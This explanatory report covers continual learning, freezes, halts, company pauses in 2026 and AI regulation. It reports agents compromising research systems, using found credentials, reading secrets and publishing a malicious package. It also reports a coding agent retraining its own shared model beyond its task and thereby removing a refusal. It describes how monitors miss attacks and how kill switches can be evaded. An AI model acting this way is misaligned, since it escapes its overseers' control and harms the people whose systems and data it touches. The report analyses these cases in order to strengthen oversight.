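Pacchiardi and colleagues use z for the internal state that a system carries forward, including its weights and memory. A frozen system's z never changes, so test results for the released version still apply a month later. When a system keeps learning, users get responses from later states (z₁, z₂ and so on) rather than from z₀, the state that was tested.

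Learning after release can be harmful even if nobody attacks the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. When it refuses a request, the user replies that they are a security professional, which is often true. Over thousands of such conversations, the assistant learns to give in when people object. Its safety training can't reliably prevent this, because its refusals depend on the same weights that the new learning changes.

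Testing every new version would take a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 online shops each have their own copy of the hypothetical refund agent, and every copy updates its weights nightly. If checking a copy for a single rare fault takes about 300 attempts, as it does for each checkpoint of a training run, checking all of them would take about 300,000 attempts a day.

A rollback after release is also harder to recover from. After rolling back an ordinary training run, a developer can usually run the same tasks again. A refund agent learned from real customers, and it can relearn those lessons only if the shop kept the conversations. The copies will also have learned different things at different times, so no single later checkpoint would suit them all. The only version they are sure to share is the original release. Returning to it would remove any fault an agent had learned since, but all 1,000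 shops would lose everything their agents had learned.

Halts still work on a system that keeps learning after release, but the monitors that trigger them can go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers calibrate these monitors on the released version. After months of learning, a monitor may halt the system for things the system now handles correctly and miss new kinds of misbehaviour. Halts could also teach the system to avoid its operator, as Orseau and Armstrong described.

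Freezing a model's learning becomes more useful if the model keeps learning after release, because the operator could freeze it as soon as something looked wrong and then test a version that stays the same. But if 1,000 copies were each learning separately, the operator would have 1,000 different frozen versions to test.

### Who has the last word on a model's values?

At present, the developer's training is the last thing to shape a model's weights before people use it. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that developers would lose it if models kept learning after release.

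Developers can remove dangerous material, such as information about biological weapons, from a model's training data, but a model that learns after release could acquire it from users. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

The essay also describes three ways the model's values might change. The most straightforward is that the work itself teaches the model the wrong thing. A developer can choose its training tasks carefully, but a deployed model would learn from whatever its users reward. The essay compares this with human jobs, where people paid by the billable hour may become less honest about their time and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. The developer also can't predict how far a habit from one kind of work will spread to others.

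The system might also revise its own aims. The essay uses AI researcher Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. Some people do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and conclude that all of them come down to maximising welfare. An agent might do something similar after noticing that honesty and helpfulness conflict, or after changing its mind about a philosophical question on which its values depend. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, and argued from this that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future but not at all about other people's. Until recently, a model lost any such conclusion when the chat ended, but one that keeps learning could retain it.

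Finally, values could spread between copies that share a memory or weight updates. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that some values are especially likely to spread. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that desire on to later copies, while a copy with more modest aims has no such reason. The three processes could also reinforce one another. For example, an agent could pick up a bad aim at work, turn it into a general principle and pass it on.

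The evidence for these processes is uneven. Experiments have shown that AI systems can learn bad behaviour from bad incentives, either through memory, as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent did, or through changes to their weights, as Hacker-Opus did. The message boards on OpenAI's package server show that behaviour can spread through shared text, but they don't show that lasting values spread this way. The idea that agents will revise their own aims rests mostly on argument, and the essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger this.

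### How developers could keep the last word

The essay suggests limiting what a model can learn after release, for example by restricting how far it can drift from the version the developer tested, or by having it store what it learns only as readable text. A filter can then check what the agent has kept, and the developer can remove the text if the agent changes too much. But an agent could copy its text files and start new agents with the same personality without stealing any weights. The *MemCut* results also show that deleting a note doesn't always remove the information in it.

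If the weights do change, the developer could repeat some of the safety training. In the essay's hypothetical example, the company does a small amount of character training, which teaches a model how to behave and what to value, before redeploying the model each day. The developer's training would then be the last change to the weights before each redeployment. But a short daily session could easily miss a habit that appears only in certain contexts, like the one Dubiński and colleagues found in GPT-4o. A daily schedule also leaves little time for testing.

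A more cautious approach is to keep the learning model inside the company and release frozen snapshots of it. According to the essay, new snapshots would probably come out "fairly often", at whatever pace the company can test them thoroughly. Today's tests and rollbacks would keep most of their usefulness. But this approach wouldn't protect the company or anyone else from the internal model, and the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model of that kind.

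Whether companies accept these limits will depend partly on how much they reduce performance. If models that learn without limits are much better at their jobs, competition will push companies to release them, and somebody will probably release an open version in any case. Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes, argues that inventing new fields of knowledge would require changes to the weights because a context window couldn't hold so much unfamiliar, interrelated material. He doubts that language models can do this at all.

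Continual learning could help safety too. If a model handled a new situation badly, its developer could correct it quickly instead of adding another line to the system prompt. The essay leaves open whether methods that teach skills well would work equally well for these corrections.

### Learning in weights compared with learning in notes

If agents could learn everything they needed through notes, developers would have little reason to accept the risks of changing weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested whether notes are enough by giving eight learning methods the same series of changing tasks, mostly with the small open model Qwen3-8B. Two methods rewrote the model's instructions or kept a playbook of notes. Four changed all of its weights, including two that used a form of self-distillation, in which an earlier version of the model supplies part of the training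 signal. The other two compressed context into small add-ons or temporary changes, and generally did little to help the model learn new tasks.

| What changed | Instructions and notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from using tools to finance to biology | Fast gains, followed by losses when the subject changed | One self-distillation method finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects |
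| Facts in Wikipedia | The largest gains on new facts, but worse answers about unchanged ones | RL gained without a matching loss, while self-distillation damaged unchanged facts |
| Weak patterns in companies' annual reports | Worse predictions for later years | Self-distillation improved predictions for later years, while RL made them worse |
| An email account that the agent itself was changing | Better than no learning | Better than no learning |

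A model can quickly lose what it learns through text. The instruction-rewriting method improved the model's performance in finance by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the model moved on to biology. On Wikipedia, the method scored 0.24 out of 1 on facts that had changed, the highest of any method, but its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

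Changing the weights could do more damage. With one of the self-distillation methods, the score for unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The experiment didn't test safety, but a similar side effect would be worrying if it affected a model's refusals. Changes to the weights would also be harder to reverse selectively. An operator can read an old set of instructions and restore one paragraph, but can't do the same with several billion numbers.

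The email experiment is closest to how people use agents. Each task was a chain of steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, a playbook of notes raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. An 8-billion-weight model at first failed every chain longer than one step. After the researchers trained it on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40.0 per cent of the three-step chains. The two methods used different models, so we can't tell from these figures which is better. Both did poorly on ten-step chains.

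The study found notes insufficient in most of its settings. This suggests that restricting agents to readable text would noticeably hurt their performance, at least for small models that don't reason before answering. Larger models may make much better use of their notes.

### Testing a system that changes

Since nobody can test every version of a continual learner, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the paths its learning might take. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long series of simulated sessions, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At regular intervals, they would test each copy with its learning paused, because a system that keeps learning during its tests might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

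Researchers could then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a system's behaviour will change, based on its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. If the monitor forecast a harmful change, the operator could step in before the system learned it. Bigelow and colleagues built an early version of this for learning within a single context. Their statistical model predicts a language model's behaviour as evidence accumulates.

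Such forecasts may fail if small differences grow. Suppose two copies start out almost identical and each update increases the difference between them by 10 per cent. After 100 updates the difference is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000 times, as large. A monitor trained on one copy would then say little about the other. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest update rules that are contractive, meaning that the same experience e always brings two different states closer together:

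d(U(z, e), U(z′, e)) ≤ κ d(z, z′), with κ < 1

Here U is the update rule and d measures the distance between two states. If κ is 0.9, about 4 per cent of the original difference remains after 30 shared experiences. This would make the system more predictable, and the effect of a bad lesson would fade without a rollback. But useful lessons would fade too, which partly defeats the purpose of continual learning.

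A simulation can also miss a rare sequence of events that leads to bad behaviour. For instance, one unusual memory might make an agent more likely to save similar memories, until they dominate its behaviour. Even if every simulated copy behaves well, the evaluators may not have tried the sequence that would have changed the system. An attacker could search for such a sequence.

For these reasons, Pacchiardi and colleagues also want limits on the learning itself. A system could stop accumulating experience at the point where forecasts become unreliable. A circuit-breaker could pause or roll back its learning when the monitor could no longer predict how the system would change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly suggests limiting how far a system can move from the tested version before it is evaluated again, and keeping a log of what the model has learned. It would also like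 to check directly, after each batch of updates, whether the parts of a network responsible for refusals are still intact, but the tools for that don't exist yet.

### An agent that retrained its own model

A released model's weights can also change when nobody has set it up to keep learning. According to Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent that was supposed to fix an application retrained the model the application used, which was also the model the agent ran on.

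Irregular, an AI security company, used an open-weights model, which an organisation can run on its own computers and modify. The coding agent and the application each ran on a separate copy of the model, and both copies loaded from the same checkpoint. The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. The model had never seen kelp, so the application initially scored 0 per cent on the test questions.

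Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular didn't mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights, training tools and deployment system. The agent identified the shared model as the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. From then on, the new version powered both the application and any new session of the coding agent.

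Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application had an obvious fix that didn't involve the model. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the project's files suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The experiments show that an agent may reasonably see retraining as part of a maintenance job if nobody has ruled it out. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary companies, because Irregular designed the system so that retraining was possible.

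In one experiment, the updated model absorbed sensitive information and could later repeat it without access to the original source. In another, the retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. These side effects reached beyond the application to every service and coding agent that used the shared model, and ending the agent's session wouldn't have reversed them.

A freeze on a system like this therefore has to cover everyone and everything that can write to the weights, including agents. Suspending the company's own training jobs would have made no difference here. The freeze also has to cover deployment, because an agent could leave the original file untouched, train a copy and switch the application to it. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model and how the result is evaluated and approved. Operators should also keep the last approved checkpoint where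 the agent can't change it, and check regularly that the weights in service match it.

Taking away a model's training tools may not be enough to pause its learning either. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* reports that an open model with 27 billion weights edited them directly, without training, and improved its score by 6.6 points. An agent that can't start a training job can still change its weights if it can write to the file that holds them.

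## How do AI companies pause learning and stop actions today?

AI companies pause learning by suspending particular training runs or tasks. They stop actions with monitoring software that blocks a step or alerts staff who can end the run. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but neither paused training for all its models. Some of their tools for stopping actions were running by September, while others were still in development.

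### OpenAI's two-week pause

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that supplied isolated computers for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply as a result. The models practised on those computers, so a measure meant to stop their actions also stopped much of their learning.

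OpenAI also suspended RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI still ran some RL on models in the class of Astra, which it was preparing for release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for those runs went to testing the new safeguards.

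A restriction on one model can leave a company's total training almost unchanged. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking, and restricted it to more secure computers. Over the following week, the computing power for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using about 2.9 times as much computing power as the Astra class:

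0.85 × 0.592 / 0.172 ≈ 2.9

The total therefore fell by only about 2 per cent. The restriction was meant to contain Astra, so the small drop doesn't mean it failed. But a pause meant to slow a company's overall progress would have to limit its computing power as well as the use of one model.

### When the largest run restarted

OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run by more than two weeks while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also set new requirements for its research systems. Code written by a model had to run in a more strongly isolated sandbox, and a single break-in could no longer be enough to give an agent internet access. OpenAI also required monitoring for all RL and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools.

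OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once these requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It described the kinds of safeguard it wanted but gave no test score the models had to reach before the run could restart, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the alignment requirement was. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its newest models again because of another incident.

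### Anthropic paused some tasks and kept others

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused only its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, so its unreleased models could keep learning from lower-risk tasks. This kind of pause is useful when the danger comes from particular tasks.

Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training to give itself time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated version of the monitoring software.

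Anthropic also paused cyber evaluations, which stopped actions without stopping any learning. Anthropic restarted its internal ones after adding real-time monitoring and moving high-risk tests to better-isolated sandboxes. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards had to accept new conditions:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
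- Before the evaluation, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task can be solved.
- The prompt tells the model what it should not do, for example "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no connection.
- A monitor follows the run, ends it if the model leaves the agreed scope, and alerts a person.

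The third and fourth conditions address problems from the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had sought help with tasks they couldn't solve, and Anthropic's models had been wrongly told in prompts that they were offline. Both conditions reduce the chance that anyone will need to stop a model, but they don't stop one that is already misbehaving.

### Blocking an action or waiting for staff

The fastest of the new controls is the classifier Anthropic uses during evaluations, which blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Anthropic has added a modified version to its higher-risk training environments. For most other internal use of its agents, the company relies on offline monitoring, which can reveal a problem but can't prevent the first harmful step because it examines records after the agent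 has acted.

OpenAI's internal procedure depends more on people. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

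Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes this as an automatic pause, but OpenAI's own wording makes staff responsible for it. The difference matters at night, when a person may not answer. The technical report on the Hugging Face incident mentions round-the-clock paging, and OpenAI was also working on software to end an evaluation if nobody responds.

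The new half-hour limit is much shorter than the five and a half hours that OpenAI's responders took to begin stopping the runs on 19 July. Agents read 956 secrets during those five and a half hours, an average of about 86 every half hour. The new limit may still be too long for some attacks. Fifteen systems installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour. A classifier would have protected all of them if it had recognised what the model was doing and blocked the package before publication.

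OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Monitoring can also stop legitimate work. For Astra's release, OpenAI prepared a similar monitor that automatically interrupts actions the user may not have authorised. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue, but a task started through the API stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor may interrupt harmless tasks, including long ones that have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

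A company can also stop a model's actions by withdrawing access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to build new tests and monitoring that covers a whole run.

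### Kill switches for customers' agents

Companies that use agents can buy a separate tool to stop them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce. An operator can use it to stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, every agent in a company's account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it.

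That promise can only cover access the product controls. In late June, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts on the package server, and during the Hugging Face incident in July, agents used other people's credentials they had found on the internet. Blocking the agents' original credentials would not have disabled those accounts or the found credentials. Before switching an agent back on, a customer also has to deal with its memory and any programs it has left running.

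In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence would stop learning and actions together, since both need chips. The think tank says existing versions of this technology would need better protection against tampering, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

| Control | What it stops | Who or what triggers the stop | Status in the companies' and Axios' accounts |
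|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real-time classifier | A tool call, then the whole task | Software | Running in internal cyber evaluations and, in altered form, in higher-risk RL |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | The flagged training run or evaluation | Staff | Running |
| OpenAI's shutdown after an unanswered alert | The flagged evaluation | Software | In development |
| OpenAI's shutdown by type | Every evaluation with a given workload, kind of agent or task | Staff | In development |
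| OpenAI's monitor for Astra users | The user's current task | Software | Prepared for Astra's release |
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | A request, session, agent or whole account | The customer's operator | Available as a product |
| Licensed AI chips | All computing on the chip | Whoever issues the licence | Proposed |

OpenAI plans to let responders halt every evaluation of a certain type without first finding each one. This would make it harder to overlook part of a model family, as the company did in July. But the plan covers evaluations, so a checkpoint in another kind of job might keep running.

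Controls triggered by a monitor work only if the monitor detects a problem, however quickly people respond to its alerts. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running the monitor ten times on each. Axios reports that it missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 in all ten. Because Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, these results don't show how much ordinary misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

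### Delaying a model that doesn't exist yet

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The new model had no weights yet and wasn't taking any actions, so the delay was neither a freeze nor a halt. Existing Claude models remained available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

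Chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to other projects, including alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said the company would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

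The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. Even so, the postponement is far shorter than six weeks because research and development continue during the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", arguing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race and the forecasters are estimating how much later the danger arrives. The delay's stated purpose is to make the next model safer, and neither assessment measures that.

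Anthropic announced another measure that the forecasters expect to have a larger effect. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before letting it help with research to make later models more capable. The wait stops one kind of action by a finished model without changing its weights. It can still slow the learning of later models, because Anthropic uses AI to help develop them.

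Lifland estimates that such a wait, if it continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's. They say even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

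In these forecasts, the wait has more effect than the postponed pretraining, partly because the wait applies to every new model. The forecasts also assume that AI will greatly speed up its own development. If it doesn't, the wait will matter less.

### Promises to pause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached this threshold, so that it could work out further safeguards. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

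When the evidence of this ability appeared, OpenAI moved Astra to more secure computers and kept its largest training run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra met the threshold. By then it considered its safeguards sufficient, so this may have been consistent with the policy. But such a promise depends heavily on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders assesses them and advises the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

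In February 2026, Anthropic removed its earlier pledge to pause. As its chief executive describes it, the company's position since then has no comparable trigger for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but Amodei doesn't say what evidence would convince the company.

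The case against pausing unilaterally rests largely on competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues that if Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of developing AI safely, and a rival that took its place would have a 60 per cent chance, then stopping would make a good outcome less likely. This conclusion depends on Anthropic being safer than its rivals, and every company in the race has reason to believe that about itself.

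Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. If making the risk very small takes many years, a slight lead over China can't give even a careful company enough time. Lifland therefore wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, the US would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

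The disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is and whether China would negotiate, and the pauses of 2026 offer little evidence on either. They weaken the claim that a company can't pause unless a rival does the same, since OpenAI suspended important training for two weeks and then released plans for Astra. A pause long enough for a company to lose its lead would be a much harder test of that claim.

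### What outsiders can check

Outsiders learn about these pauses mostly from the companies themselves, sometimes only afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks and had already resumed most of it, so the pause had probably begun before the mid-August statements. Anthropic may not have regarded pausing selected tasks as slowing down, but outsiders had no way to know about the pause until the company disclosed it.

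The pretraining delay is just as hard to verify. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining other models and would now use the computing power for the later stages of their training. There is no evidence that this happened, but OpenAI's figures for August show that computing power moves easily from one model to another. To check whether a delay slows a company down, an outsider would need to see how the company uses all its computing power.

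Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Adler also thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent incidents. Anthropic has taken a step towards outside verification by giving independent evaluators permanent access to its safety practices, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

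A test of monitoring shows whether anyone would notice a problem, but not how long it would take to stop every copy of a model. OpenAI's 30-minute limits are targets, and its August announcement gives no measured times for a complete stop. The July incident provides a rough figure for the old procedures, ten days from the first stopped runs on 19 July to the discovery of the overlooked checkpoint on 29 July. A drill could measure how long the new procedures take. Staff would receive a realistic, unannounced alert, and an outside observer would record when the last copy stopped, counting copies in training jobs and older checkpoints still in use.

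## Do laws and standards require a stop, a freeze or both?

European law will require a way to stop certain AI systems, but not before December 2027. It doesn't require a freeze, and neither do the US rules on medical software. Both let a system keep learning within limits that its maker has set and assessed in advance. California considered a shutdown requirement in 2024 but doesn't have one. None of these rules explicitly covers an agent's memory, so whether anyone would have to clear contaminated memory depends on how broadly regulators interpret them.

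### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Others are because they are part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. An online shop's refund agent would probably not qualify on either ground.

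*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under point 4(e), the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state.

This requirement concerns actions. Article 14 doesn't mention training or weights, so a button could satisfy it by stopping a hiring system from ranking applicants, even if a training job kept updating the system from last week's decisions. The words "safe state" rule out a button that leaves a task dangerously half done.

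Point 4(d) adds that the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. For example, a recruiter could put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, but couldn't take back a rejection letter already sent.

### Systems that keep learning

The Act comes closest to regulating learning itself in its rule on feedback loops. Suppose a hiring system slightly favours graduates of one university. The company hires more of them, so the next round of training data contains more successful employees from that university, and the system favours its graduates more strongly. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and to address any loops that remain.

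A freeze would stop the feedback loop, but filtering the training data or testing each update for bias might also stop it. Article 15 lets the provider choose the method. It also mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one way to make a system robust, so a provider could use a rollback but doesn't have to.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Changes that come from continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the original assessment. Recital 128 describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

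Much therefore depends on how broad the provider's original plan is. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that regularly retrains a hiring system on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its accuracy across demographic groups. If the original assessment covered such shifts, the retailer can keep retraining. A broad plan saves the provider from repeated assessments but makes the first one harder, because that assessment has to cover versions that don't exist yet.

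Assessing systems one at a time can also miss effects between them. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm system sets its thresholds using the first system's risk ratings. An update to the risk system, fully covered by its plan, could make the alarms less reliable even though nobody had changed the alarm system. A rollback could also make them less reliable if the hospital had adjusted the alarms to the newer ratings.

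### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the stop-button and feedback-loop rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to.

Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether months of learning from users would count as a change in design. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

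Going by the dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision, the rule on planned changes in Article 43 has applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 43 is in the fifth. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 43 has little practical effect for now.

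### Locked and adaptive medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began working on this problem early because it reviews medical devices before sale and often reviews significant changes to them. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan may get a different result next month.

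The paper divides this process into learning, in which the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, in which the manufacturer deploys the new version. A manufacturer can therefore freeze the version that doctors use while a development copy keeps learning.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission for future changes to a device when it applies to sell it. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. The December 2024 version, which sets out the policy in detail, covers both manual updates and updates that software makes automatically.

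Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. Its plan allows retraining on new scans, as long as each new version finds at least 90 per cent of the cancers in a test set and raises false alarms for no more than 8 per cent of healthy patients. A retrained version finds 93 per cent of the cancers but raises false alarms for 11 per cent of healthy patients. The manufacturer can't release it under the plan, so the older version stays in use. If the next version meets both criteria, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

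According to the FDA, if a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the agency could seek to seize it or ask a court to block its sale. Although the FDA's guidance isn't binding, manufacturers must comply with the underlying law.

Monitoring matters because a version can pass its tests and still do badly in hospitals. The 2019 paper proposed that manufacturers monitor real-world performance, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to include monitoring in their plans. Section 515C of the US law on medical devices lets the FDA require a plan to include safety labelling and performance standards for each change, and to say who must be notified if the device doesn't work as intended. It does not list a return to an earlier version. Manufacturers would still be wise to keep the last good version ready, since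 a notification does not by itself protect the next patient.

### California's shutdown bill and the law that followed

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to stop both a model's learning and its actions. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping three separate things: the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model under the developer's control, and the operation of all derivatives under the developer's control. Derivatives included fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software.

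The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly and to have a written protocol describing when it would do so. It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Naming derivatives was sensible, as OpenAI's discovery of an overlooked checkpoint on 29 July 2026 shows. But the definition didn't cover copies outside the developer's control, and a full shutdown wouldn't have required anyone to restore earlier weights or clean up what a model had left behind. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

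SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on transparency instead. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. But if a developer promises in its framework to do so in certain circumstances, breaking that promise could violate the law.

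SB 53 also covers models based on the computing power used to train them, as do parts of the EU AI Act. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that training compute would become a less reliable measure if models gained abilities through use.

### Restricting training or restricting use

Governments that wanted to halt dangerous AI across many companies would also have to choose between a stop, a freeze or both. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three activities a government might need the power to restrict: training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training.

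Restricting training can prevent a dangerous model from being created. Once the model exists, though, anyone who has its weights can run it without more training, so Barnett and colleagues argue that governments would then have to focus on inference. A training limit would still help by preventing a more capable successor. Limits on post-training would also matter, because fine-tuning can bring out new abilities with far less computing power than the original training.

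Some proposed tools would affect only training or only inference. Chips designed only for inference would let people run existing models but not train new ones efficiently, which amounts to a freeze built into the hardware. A switch that turns off the chips in a data centre would stop both training and inference. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to such controls, but they rate inference-only chips as needing significant work.

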